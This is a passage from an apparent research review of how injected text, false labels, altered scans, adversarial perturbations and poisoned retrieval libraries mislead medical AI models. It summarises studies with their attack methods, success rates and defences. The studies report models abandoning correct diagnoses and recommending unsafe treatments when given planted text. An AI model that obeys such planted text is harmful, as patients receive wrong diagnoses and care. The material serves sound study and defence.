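The brain MRI study seems to define attack success differently. When Akbasli and colleagues added text that people could not see, median accuracy was 0.43 and the median attack success rate was 0.57. With a defensive prompt, the figures were 0.56 and 0.44. Both pairs add up to exactly 1, so attack success here is probably the share of wrong answers. If so, it includes mistakes the models would have made anyway. The median model was already wrong on 31% of the unaltered scans, so the unseen text added roughly 26 points of error, not 57.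 That is still a large increase, but the 0.57 is not comparable with GPT-4o's 67%.

### Commands and false statements

A pathologist's label influenced models at least as strongly as the instructions in the oncology study, even though the label contains no instructions.

In the pen-mark study, Clusmann and colleagues gave slides from 72 patients to Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and collected 3,888 observations. Three of the tasks were to stage a bowel tumour, count the cancerous lymph nodes, and identify the mutation in a thyroid cancer. Without a label, the models averaged 52%, 31% and 64% accuracy on these tasks. With a correct label, both Claude models were right every time and GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. With a false label, all three models were wrong every time.

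For the fourth task, naming the organ a tumour came from, the researchers used the logos of two invented hospitals, one for ovarian cancer and one for prostate cancer. The models mostly answered according to the logo, even though it isn't evidence about the particular slide. Their accuracy was between 18% and 43% without a logo, 90% to 100% with the matching one, and 0% to 9% with the wrong one.

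The models read the slides so badly that following the label was reasonable. But a model that follows the label is useless as a second opinion, because it will repeat the pathologist's mistakes. The researchers also asked the models to flag suspicious or conflicting cases, but the models flagged falsely labelled slides significantly more often than unlabelled ones only in the mutation task.

How often slides contain such text depends on the department. In the German survey, 18.1% of slides carried marks and two-thirds of those had readable text, or roughly one slide in eight overall. In a large public research collection, the share of marked slides ranged from under 1% for ovarian cancer to 33% for prostate cancer.

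Models have obeyed commands in images less often in recent tests outside medicine. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (November 2026) tested six general models on commands in ordinary documents, supplied either as text or as pictures of the same text. When the document was a picture, Gemini carried out about half of the commands to add something to its answer or change the format, and the other five models carried out fewer than 12%. GPT-5-nano obeyed more than 72% of these commands in text and none in pictures. A Qwen model obeyed a different command, to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase, in most of its responses to pictures, but the commercial models almost never did.

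Part of this protection may come from models giving less weight to text in pictures, which isn't the same as detecting an attack. The kind of text probably matters too. A well-trained model has some chance of detecting a command to add a phrase, because the command has nothing to do with the user's question. A false label is probably harder to detect because it answers that question. However, the studies used different models and images, so this explanation is still a guess.

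### Text that people can't see

An attacker can hide text in a medical image so that a model can read it without the radiologist noticing, but hiding it often makes it less effective at fooling the model.

Human reviewers could not see the hidden text in the brain MRI study, but it raised the median false-positive rate from about 0.41 to 0.84. The visible report had a larger effect, producing a false alarm on every healthy scan.

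In the oncology study, hiding the text made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core, but the Claude models did better when it was hidden. With one method of hiding, the miss rate of Claude 3 Opus dropped from 69% to 14%, well below the 35% of cancers it missed with no added text. An attack is unlikely to have made the model better at detecting cancer, so the 14% figure mostly reflects how noisy results from 18 patients can be.

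In their bleeding test, Zhang and colleagues disguised false text as a normal part of the surgical display. The disguised and obvious versions both lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.50. The disguised text misled the two Gemini models less than the obvious text did. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 93% of the bleeding with the disguised text, against 77% with the obvious text. The test used only ten clips, so differences of this size between models may not appear in a larger test, but the o4-mini-high result is enough to show that an attack can work without looking strange on the screen.

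### Telling the model to be careful

The cheapest defence is to add a warning to the prompt. All of the results so far are mixed or poor.

Clusmann and colleagues reminded the models of their ethical duties, which cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but made no significant difference to the other three models. They also had a second copy of each model look for malicious content in the image and correct the first copy's answer. This failed for the same three models, which isn't surprising, since the second copy read the same text and had the same weaknesses.

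For half of the observations in the pen-mark study, the researchers told the models to look only at the tissue and warned them that labels could mislead. With this warning, accuracy on images with false labels and logos rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but stayed at zero for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy with correct labels rose from 91% to 100%, so it may have followed the labels more closely after the warning.

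The defensive prompt in the brain MRI study worked somewhat better. Against unseen text, it lowered the median attack success rate from 0.57 to 0.44. If that rate is the share of wrong answers, the prompt removed about half of the error that the text had added. This is still far from good enough, because the median false-positive rate was 0.67 even with the prompt, and three of the ten models kept reporting a tumour in every healthy brain.

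Asking a model to reason step by step can raise or lower its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. With false text in the video, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% and lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. A hospital would have to test its own model to know whether the instruction helps.

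The intermediate answers went wrong too, especially those on flow and amount. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text distorts what the model perceives and doesn't just override its final decision. They may be right, but a model could also take its verdict from the text and then describe the blood to match, and its written reasoning would look much the same. The distinction matters because the researchers suggest detecting attacks by looking for contradictions between a model's observations and its verdict. That can only work if some of the observations stay accurate, as those on colour mostly did.

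### Newer models and medically trained ones

The newest general models with published results on medical images did no better than the old ones. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026 on 52 magnified photographs of skin, half showing melanomas and half harmless moles. When they added a single word that always contradicted the biopsy, accuracy fell from between 58% and 62% to between 0% and 2%.

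The models could barely do the task before the word was added to the images. They gave the wrong diagnosis about 40% of the time, when a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, and Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. With the word added, they were almost always wrong. They had little confidence in their own reading for the word to override, although their average stated confidence was between 69 and 87 out of 100 on the unaltered images and stayed about the same under attack.

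The attack also made the models seem more dependable. When Güler and colleagues asked the same question three times, the models contradicted themselves on 15% to 25% of the photographs without the added word, but gave the same wrong answer in at least 98% of cases with it. A user who repeated the question as a check would therefore be reassured. The rest of the output hardly changed, so nothing else in the answer would look wrong.

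Güler and colleagues call this a worst case because they knew the right diagnosis and always planted the opposite. If someone chose the word at random, a model that always followed it would be right half the time, which is not much worse than these models did unaided. That is somewhat reassuring about accidental text, but less so about an attacker who wants a particular result for a particular patient regardless of the true diagnosis.

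One part of the experiment bears on Brendan Kelly's warning about DICOM headers. When the researchers put the word only in the image file's metadata, the effect was practically the same. This is good evidence that text outside the pixels can change a general model's answer. But the researchers uploaded ordinary image files to the companies' consumer websites, and they could not see which fields the websites read or how they passed them on. The result therefore doesn't show that a hospital product would pass a DICOM header to its model. It is surprising enough that somebody should repeat the test with direct access to the models.

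Other tests from late 2026 involve older or smaller models. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make Google's open model Gemma 3 recommend a particular drug by placing text in medical images. They succeeded in 18 of 19 cases with one kind of text and 9 of 19 with another.

Medical training might help. Specially trained models are probably less easily misled by added text, according to *Forschende aus Mainz und Dresden beschreiben mögliche Schwachstelle populärer KI-Modelle* (2025), Universitätsmedizin Mainz's press release on the pen-mark study. The Mainz team is developing such a model for pathology, so it has relevant expertise but also an interest in the claim being true.

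The little available evidence doesn't support this hope. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-Med, a medically trained research model, and a general Qwen model on 344 photographs of skin lesions. Averaged over the two models, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on cancers and on other lesions) fell from 0.741 to 0.384 when the image carried text with the wrong diagnosis. In one arrangement, LLaVA-Med gave consistent wrong answers in 48% of cases and Qwen in 40%. Both models are small, and LLaVA-Med is much less capable than a modern commercial product, so this is weak evidence against the Mainz view. It does show that medical training alone is not enough to protect a model from misleading text in an image.

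Paul and colleagues also gave the models tools, including one that searches for similar past cases. On unaltered photographs, the tools improved accuracy slightly. With misleading text, they lowered accuracy to between 0.25 and 0.27, because the search tool also picked up the text and returned cases that matched the false diagnosis. Neutral text without a diagnosis didn't have this effect on the search tool, so the meaning of the words mattered, not just the presence of text. In one arrangement, the model and the search tool agreed on a wrong answer in 55% of all cases. A doctor would reasonably take that agreement as confirmation.

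### How far this carries over to a hospital

The basic finding, that text in a medical image can override what the image shows, is about as well supported as any in this field. Jan Clusmann and Jakob Kather co-wrote the oncology, pen-mark, surgical and Gemma studies, but other groups ran the brain MRI study and the two studies of skin photographs and got similar results.

It's much less clear what this means for the products hospitals buy. None of these studies tested a model approved for diagnosis, and no published study appears to have tested one of the report-drafting products now in use or on trial. A more accurate product might rely more on the image, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the most accurate model in the surgical study and the hardest to mislead. However, the ability to read images well evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on them. In the tests by Restrepo and colleagues,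 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could read the X-rays well but still followed text that contradicted them.

The tasks were also far simpler than real reporting. Most were yes-or-no questions or offered a short list of options, so one false statement could determine the answer. A drafted report covers many findings, and nobody has measured whether misleading text about one finding would change that part of the draft, affect the other findings, or produce a contradiction that the radiologist would notice.

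Most of the studies also gave the model one image at a time rather than a full stack of CT slices. The closest test of a stack is the one with surgical videos. When the false text appeared in a single frame, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 0.80 to 0.71 or 0.73, depending on the frame, but o4-mini-high's fell from 0.65 to 0.44 or 0.39. Text on one slice might therefore do less harm than the single-image studies suggest, at least with some models.

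The researchers put the text into the image themselves and gave it to the model. In a hospital, the image would first have to get into the archive, pass the checks that select scans for the AI tool, and go through any resizing or cropping by the software. Any of these steps could accidentally remove the text or make it unreadable. In the study by Paul and colleagues, swapping the order of two processing steps changed the share of cases in which the model and the search tool were both wrong from 55% to 35%. The published success rates are therefore estimates of how often an attack works once the text has arrived intact, and the chance that a complete attack succeeds must be lower.

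Almost none of these steps apply when a doctor or patient uploads a picture to a public chatbot, because the upload goes more or less straight to the model, as it did when Güler and colleagues sent theirs.

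## Do models obey text placed in patient records?

Records may be an easier route for prompt injection than scans because their text reaches a model intact. GPT-5-nano, for example, followed commands in text that it ignored in pictures. False statements in medical text also change models' answers, often in a large share of cases, and the usual defences mostly catch commands rather than false statements. But the highest success rates come from short exam questions and simulated chats, and real records are much longer and messier.

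### Commands and clinical opinions

Some injected text gives the model an order, which software can often recognise by its form because clinical notes rarely address a computer. Other injected text only states an opinion, such as a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. A reader has to know whether the opinion fits the patient to catch a false one.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* describes how Liam Kearns, a software developer, used invented patients to test prompt injection on a working application that writes hospital reports. Kearns ran the attacks before and after redesigning the application so that each agent could reach only the data and tools it needed. Attacks with goals outside the report, such as disclosing records or misusing a tool, succeeded in 21.7% of trials before the redesign and 2.5% after it. Attacks placed in the clinical text fields to change a Covid-19 diagnosis succeeded in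 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 after it.

The models were small and cheap, and Kearns alone scored the results, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the explanation for the gap is convincing. An application can block a model from opening another patient's file, but not from writing a diagnosis when that is the model's job.

### When every agent reads the same note

Some experimental medical systems have several AI agents discuss a case before they answer, as doctors do in a case conference. In *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026), Fardin Ahsan Sakib, Ziwei Zhu and Özlem Uzuner tested whether the other agents would catch a false note.

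The researchers used two such systems, MDAgents and MedAgents. MDAgents gives easy cases to one agent and hard ones to a team, while MedAgents has a group of specialist agents discuss each case until they agree. Both ran on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and MDAgents also ran on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers took 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and added to each case one passage supporting a randomly chosen wrong answer. They wrote eight kinds of passage, two using commands and six using persuasion.

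An attack counted as successful if a system that had answered correctly switched to the attacker's answer. This avoids the problem of weak baselines in some of the imaging studies.

With Qwen, the attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama, they succeeded in 52.2% against a single model and 60.9% against MDAgents. Discussion among agents slightly reduced the success rate with Qwen but increased it with Llama. In one case, MDAgents correctly recommended preventive medication for a newborn exposed to HIV, but after a single note was added, it recommended only reassurance.

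Voting corrects mistakes when the voters make different ones. If three agents are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, at least two of them are wrong in only about 10% of cases:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

If the same note misleads all three, their vote is wrong as often as any one of them. Something close to this happened in MDAgents with Llama. Most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack, and in almost two thirds with the added passage. In the attacked records, that wrong answer was nearly always the one the attacker intended.

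Earlier studies of agent teams put the attack in one agent or in the discussion, so the other agents still had clean information and could disagree. A malicious note in the patient's record reaches every agent, unless the designers give the agents different parts of the record.

### How seven existing defences fared

Three of the defences the researchers tried change only the prompt. One warns the model about the record, another repeats the task after the record, and the third marks where the record begins and ends. Two detectors, PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel, flag a suspicious record, and the system then gives no answer. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete the injected text. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data.

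The table averages the published results for MDAgents with Llama, the most vulnerable system, and separates commands from persuasion.

| Defence | Success of commands | Success of persuasion | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% | 81% |
| Warning in the prompt | 98% | 49% | 79% |
| Task repeated after the record | 96% | 42% | 78% |
| Markers around the record | 98% | 50% | 80% |
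| PromptGuard 2 | 0% | 48% | 81% |
| DataSentinel | 14% | 45% | 81% |
| PromptArmor | 2% | 31% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 74% | 48% | 62% |
| The researchers' own check | 15% | 5% | 81% |

PromptGuard 2 blocked every command but did not make persuasive passages any less successful. PromptArmor did best of the seven defenses, but persuasive passages still worked in almost a third of cases. Changing the prompt barely helped here, although the effect depends on the model. With Qwen, the warning cut the overall attack success rate against MDAgents from 26.8% to 18.7%.

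The researchers' own method worked far better than any of these against persuasion, but worse than PromptArmor against commands. A hospital could presumably use both methods.

### Checking opinions against findings

The method came from a test of cases in which an injection had worked. The researchers showed the model the injected passage separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these cases. It had enough medical knowledge to recognize that the passage was unsupported, but hadn't used it when answering the original question.

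Their defence makes that check a separate step, after the system has given its first answer:

1. A small model sorts the sentences of the record into findings and judgments. Symptoms, measurements and test results are findings. Diagnoses, recommendations and instructions are judgments. For the patient with the lung nodule, its measured size would be a finding, and the opinion that it is probably harmless would be a judgment.
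2. A larger model looks for any judgment that supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If there is none, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgment against the findings and general medical knowledge. It doesn't receive the system's answer, and its instructions tell it to disregard who supposedly made the claim.
4. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again from what remains.

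When the researchers left out the first step, a false note could serve as evidence for itself, and a note that claimed expert agreement succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

With the full method, attacks on MedQA succeeded in only 4% to 7% of cases, and accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point. Attackers who knew how the defence worked succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. An attacker who could read the system's answer and rewrite the text up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% against an undefended system. Most people who can write in a patient's record would probably not get that many tries.

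The method also deletes true opinions that the model can't confirm. When the researchers added a correct note to the MedQA cases, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but it was only 93% with the defence. On much harder questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but the defence reduced it to 52%. This is a serious drawback for a hospital, because a specialist's opinion is most valuable when the model couldn't have reached it alone.

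The method assumes the findings are correct, which is a stated limitation. It can't detect an altered laboratory value, such as the false potassium result in the 2018 demonstration, and might delete a doctor's correct opinion for contradicting that value. The sorting model also treats earlier diagnoses and reported scan results as findings, so ordinary history could cause similar problems. If a note wrongly lists the patient's nodule as "known benign", the mistake may well pass as medical history, and nothing would check it.

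### Who appears to have said it

False claims mislead models more when they seem to come from a professional. For *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 10,932 medical questions and wrote false but plausible statements supporting the wrong answers. They tested 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models abandoned about half of the answers they had got right.

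The models abandoned 69.5% of their correct answers when the sentence cited an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, and 65.2% when it made the claim without citing a source. They abandoned only 18.5% when it reported what the patient believed. The researchers found a similar pattern when they swapped the sources among a smaller set of questions, so the gap doesn't come from giving the patients weaker claims.

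Discounting patients' beliefs is partly sensible, since a note can accurately record a belief that is wrong. But this protection disappears when a doctor copies a remark from a patient's questionnaire into the notes as fact, as in the earlier lung nodule example. A model that would have discounted the remark in the questionnaire would probably accept it in the notes. Zhou and colleagues didn't test copied text, but their results suggest this.

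A model could be good at medicine and still be easy to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the highest accuracy without false text (83.5%) but changed 65.0% of its correct answers when false text was added. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and changed 36.1%. Longer reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude somewhat more resistant and both Gemini models less resistant. Warning that the added text might be false lowered the false text's success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models that received the warning, but the rate remained between 28.5% and 57.4%.

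### How harmful the answers are

A panel of clinicians, students and researchers reviewed 89 of the *MedMisBench* answers and judged that 34 (38%) were wrong, had relied on the false text and could cause serious harm. That rate doesn't apply to the whole test, because the sample seems to have contained a higher share of failures. In the sample, 84% of answers were wrong, compared with 62% in the whole test.

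Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, made harm the main measure of their benchmark. It has 9,697 cases, but only 1,226 contain an attack. In 644 of these the injected text is in the user's question, and in 582 it is in a document that the system has retrieved. The others are ordinary or ambiguous questions, which help to show whether a defence makes a model less useful. An AI judge rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and the benchmark reports two rates:

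attack success rate = answers rated 2 or higher / all attacked cases

clinical harm event rate = answers rated 3 or higher / all attacked cases

The choice of rating threshold can greatly change the results. Qwen-2.5-72B gave an answer rated 2 or higher in 77.6% of cases when the injected text was in the user's question and 53.1% when it was in a document. At a threshold of 3, the rates were 65.7% and 7.8%. Lee and colleagues report that text in documents more often affected an answer's framing, citations or format than its concrete medical advice. Some medically trained models did much worse. Meditron-70B, for example, gave an answer rated 3 or higher in 53.1% of the document attacks.

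These figures are rough. The models are old, and the published percentages imply only 64 document attacks per model, so one answer changes a rate by 1.6 points. The judge's output was unusable for about 27% of the attacked cases, and the benchmark counts those as the worst outcome, which is cautious but raises the rates. Neither measure subtracts the harm that a model would have done without the injected text.

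In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), injected text led three small commercial models to recommend an unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of 108 simulated chats with patients (94.4%). In 75 of the chats, the models still gave the bad advice two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. The team then tested its most dangerous scenario, thalidomide during pregnancy, on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These models recommended the drug in 14 of 15 runs with the injection and in none without it.

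This is good evidence that a chatbot's safety training can fail badly. It is weaker evidence about patient records, because the researchers added the text to the patient's own message, as malicious software in a web browser might. Models are supposed to follow the user's instructions, and in *MPIB*, text in the user's question did far more harm than text in a document. The main test also had only 12 scenarios, which the team repeated three times on each model.

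### Influence that nobody intended

Doctors can mislead a model by saying what they expect. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a University of Toronto study in which Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues gave ten models 400 questions in the style of a radiology board exam, half of them with images. The researchers added a confident, expert-sounding remark, a hint that the more sophisticated answer was better, or a prominent but misleading fact.

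| Added remark | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident expert opinion | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Preference for the sophisticated answer | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. On the image questions, the models scored below that under all three remarks, which means the remarks steered them to wrong answers rather than just confusing them. Asking the models to look for misleading cues before answering recovered 15.8 points on these questions, and showing them an example of the mistake recovered 24.9. Accuracy was still well below its starting level in both cases.

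The remark was in the question and not in a patient's record, so a model might give the same words less weight in an old report. The stated reason for a scan falls between a question and a record. A referring doctor often writes a suspected diagnosis there, and a drafting model may receive it next to the radiologist's request. If that diagnosis is confident but mistaken, it could well have a similar effect.

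### From exam questions to long records

An exam question is close to ideal for an attacker because the case fits in a few paragraphs, the model has to choose one answer, and the false text bears directly on that choice. In a real record, the same sentence would be one of hundreds, many of them correct. A second test in *MedMisBench* suggests that competing statements weaken the effect. The models changed 51.5% of their correct answers after a single false sentence, but only 18.7% when the researchers added a false statement for every wrong answer and a true one for the right answer. Real records won't always contain such a direct statement of the truth, so the benefit may be smaller.

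In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) ran the test closest to hospital practice, using notes from 300 real admissions. They had one model add a possible diagnosis that was absent from the record, and had another summarise the patient's stay. The study examined what happens when AI tools write notes that other AI tools later read, so the additions imitate a tool's mistake rather than an attack.

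The main model included the added diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis commonly occurs with the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it doesn't. For five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always still described the diagnosis as only a possibility, and standard quality scores did not detect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the additions considered only 14 truly unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

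These rates are lower than most from exam questions, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The additions were tentative, and nobody asked the model about them. A good summary may mention a possibility that a note raises, so some of these cases aren't failures.

Models can also accept more forceful text when it appears in genuine documents. In a test described in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), researchers added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries, and the models frequently repeated it. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that, in the same study, the altered summaries misled models more often than social media conversations did.

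Exam questions probably make the defences look better than they would in a hospital. Exam writers include every finding a candidate needs, so a model that checks a false opinion usually has the evidence to reject it. In a real record, the decisive result may be missing or in another clinic's letter. The check by Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner already worked less well on *MPIB*, where models write free text instead of choosing an option. It cut harmful answers by MDAgents with Qwen from 154 to 82 out of 582, whereas on MedQA it removed more than 80% of successful attacks. It also needs one model call per sentence, which costs about $2 per 1,000 exam cases but would cost far more for patients with hundreds of documents.

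The exam studies are therefore better evidence of which kinds of text mislead a model than of how often a model would be misled when used for a patient. None of these experiments tested a false statement that had been copied into several documents.

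## What injection adds to the older threat of altered scans

Someone who can write text into a hospital's image archive may also be able to alter the images. A false tumour on a CT scan misleads doctors as well as software, so a sceptic could accept every finding that models obey injected instructions and still doubt that prompt injection makes hospitals much less safe. An experiment from 2019 is the best evidence for this view.

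### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed in separate tests that an attacker could get hold of scans inside a hospital and that altered scans could fool radiologists.

A hospital gave the team permission to attack its radiology department. One night they waited for the cleaners to open the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner and the image network. They could control it from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. As a test, they scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which travelled in readable form even on the connection meant to encrypt them. Within ten minutes the team also had the user names and passwords of more than 27 staff. This part of the study is evidence only about access, because no radiologist at the hospital diagnosed an altered scan.

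The researchers trained image-generating software on a public collection of lung scans to add cancerous nodules or replace them with healthy tissue. Three radiologists with two to seven years' experience then read 100 scans, 70 of them altered. In the first 80, which they read without knowing about the attack, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and cleared 94% of those whose cancer the software had removed (90%, counting by patient in the detailed results). They thought a third of the false cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

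The researchers explained the attack to the radiologists before the last 20 scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients whose scans had cancer added and 87% of those whose scans had cancer removed. These percentages are rough, because this round had only five scans of each kind. The radiologists also mistook some genuine scans for fakes, so simply telling doctors to be suspicious can cause other errors.

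The team gave the first 80 scans to a program that had won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer. According to the paper's introduction, the program misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered, but the detailed results show that it found cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removed ones. It did about as badly as the radiologists. The program is old, but a newer one might do no better, since a good cancer detector should also identify a convincing fake as cancer.

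The fakes had to be convincing. When the researchers used a simpler program that pasted real tumours into healthy scans, one of the radiologists, who knew that some scans were fake, identified all ten fakes. The radiologist also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Mirsky and colleagues proposed encrypting the traffic and having the scanner digitally sign each scan, so that any later change would invalidate the signature. DICOM already supported such signatures, but the team had never seen a hospital archive use them. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its customers didn't encrypt their image traffic because "it is not common practice". In *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery*, Schneier (2019) commented that the medical device industry didn't seem to have thought about data integrity and authentication at all.

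A scanner's digital signature would expose text that someone added to the image after the scan, just as it would expose a false tumour. It would not help with a referral letter, which doesn't come from a scanner.

### Changes that only software notices

A false tumour deceives both people and software, whereas an adversarial perturbation is meant to deceive only the software. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) used such perturbations to fool image classifiers in three medical fields, both with and without inside knowledge of the model.

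A year later, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in the journal Science, described a photograph of a harmless mole that a classifier labelled benign with more than 99% confidence. After a change to the photograph that no person could see, the classifier labelled the mole malignant with 100% confidence.

Such an attack doesn't always require a break-in. Finlayson and colleagues imagined an insurer that runs a photograph of a mole through a classifier before it pays for removal. The clinic seeking payment takes the photograph, so it can change the image before sending it. If the insurer's model read text, the clinic could just as easily send misleading text.

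*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a similar failure, in which a brain tumour model's accuracy fell from 87% to below 12%, and warns that attackers can steer a model towards a specific wrong diagnosis. However, many of the strongest attacks assume the attacker has a copy of the model, which is unlikely for an outsider. Without one, an attacker has to calculate the change to the scan on a different model and hope that it also works on the real one.

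Image changes calculated on one model sometimes mislead another. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used freely available models to calculate changes that left the diseased part of each image untouched, then tested them on six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge scored how well each attack produced a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The scores were 0.79 and 0.75 for two small open models, and just under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are ratings, so 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of the diagnoses were wrong.

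Ghosh and colleagues also say their changes are subtle enough to deceive human experts, but the evidence for this is weak. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated image quality and preferred the new method to two older ones, which is a much easier test than asking radiologists to pick out the altered images. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, which tested a single diagnostic program, also left open how perturbed images affect radiologists' own diagnoses.

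*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) covers another kind of change, made by an image generator guided by written descriptions. According to the paper, a real attacker would need to be able to change images before the model reads them, take over the software that processes them, or alter them in transit. Whether these attacks carry over to independently trained models is still unknown.

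A wrong label or an outdated note can easily end up in a record by accident, but Finlayson and colleagues put the chance of adversarial noise arising that way at close to zero. Ordinary image faults are a separate problem, and some models handle them badly. When *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 types of disturbance to medical images, performance on questions about the images dropped by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by less than 20% for the medically trained models.

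### False cases in a reference library

Some medical AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation. When a doctor submits an X-ray, the software searches a library of images and reports and passes the closest matches to the model, which usually makes its answers more accurate. But a false report in the library can also reach the model, and unlike a false note in one patient's record, it can affect patients it isn't about.

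Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, tested this with an attack called MedThreatRAG. Their attacker can't edit the library directly but can contribute cases through its regular updates. Some versions of the attack also assume access to the search model. The researchers measured F1, a score that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. On one set of chest X-rays, the small medical model LLaVA-Med scored 58.0 without a library and 79.0 with a clean one. With the most heavily poisoned library it scored 51.4, lower than with no library.

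That result required a poisoning level of 35%, which Zuo and colleagues call minimal. An outside contributor would struggle to supply that much of a large hospital's library unnoticed. At 15%, the score was 59.3, about the same as with no library. Zuo and colleagues also conclude that a single false entry can steer the output, but they don't test that in their main results.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic amount of poisoning in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their attack, M³Att, adds entries that make up less than 1% of the library. The attacker doesn't know what doctors will ask and has no access to the answering model, but does need a sample of the library's contents, which repeated queries might reveal. Across five models, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average.

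The average combines very different results across tasks. On one set of pathology images, GPT-5's score fell from 92% to 77% or 69%, depending on the search model, on a scale where guessing earns zero. On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, it fell from 94% to 92% at worst. Yang and colleagues used plausible medical errors in the retrieved text because, they report, models can correct obvious ones. Three simple filters for suspicious entries did little to change how often the search found the false cases.

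The third attack, described in *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), slightly changes the submitted image, without altering the library, so that the search returns reports on the wrong disease. The attacker has to be able to submit images and know roughly how such systems work, but doesn't need access to the models inside. The team altered 100 normal chest X-rays and counted an attack as successful if another AI model judged that the resulting report described pneumonia.

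Shang and colleagues report a headline success rate of over 90%, but the rate depends heavily on the search model and the size of the change. With LLaVA-Med writing the report and the smallest change, it was 98% with one search model, 48% with another and 14% with the third. Older attacks also reached about 95% on the first model, which seems unusually easy to mislead. With one of four standard defences in place, the attack succeeded in 39% to 57% of cases. Half of the reports in the team's library described the disease in question, which probably made a wrong match easier than in a hospital's more varied collection.

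### How the attacks compare

The table marks what experiments have measured and what researchers have only argued or assumed.

| | Altered scan | Adversarial perturbation | Poisoned library | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Realistic image generation; simple pasting failed (measured with one radiologist) | Mathematics or suitable software (argued) | Writing plausible reports, often also image changes (argued) | Ordinary writing in the simplest cases (argued) |
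| Access | Changing scans in storage or in transit (interception measured in one hospital) | Changing or supplying the image (assumed) | Adding cases to the library (assumed) | Adding any text that the model reads (assumed in most tests) |
| Visibility to a clinician | Usually none, even after a warning (measured) | Change hard to see, real disease still visible (weakly measured) | None unless the product shows its sources (argued) | From obvious to invisible (measured for text in images) |
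| Patients affected | One per scan, more with automation (argued) | One per image (argued) | Potentially many (partly measured) | Usually one per record (argued) |
| Leading an agent to act | Through a false finding (argued) | Through a false finding (argued) | Through a false answer (argued) | Through a false finding or a direct order (measured in a simulation) |

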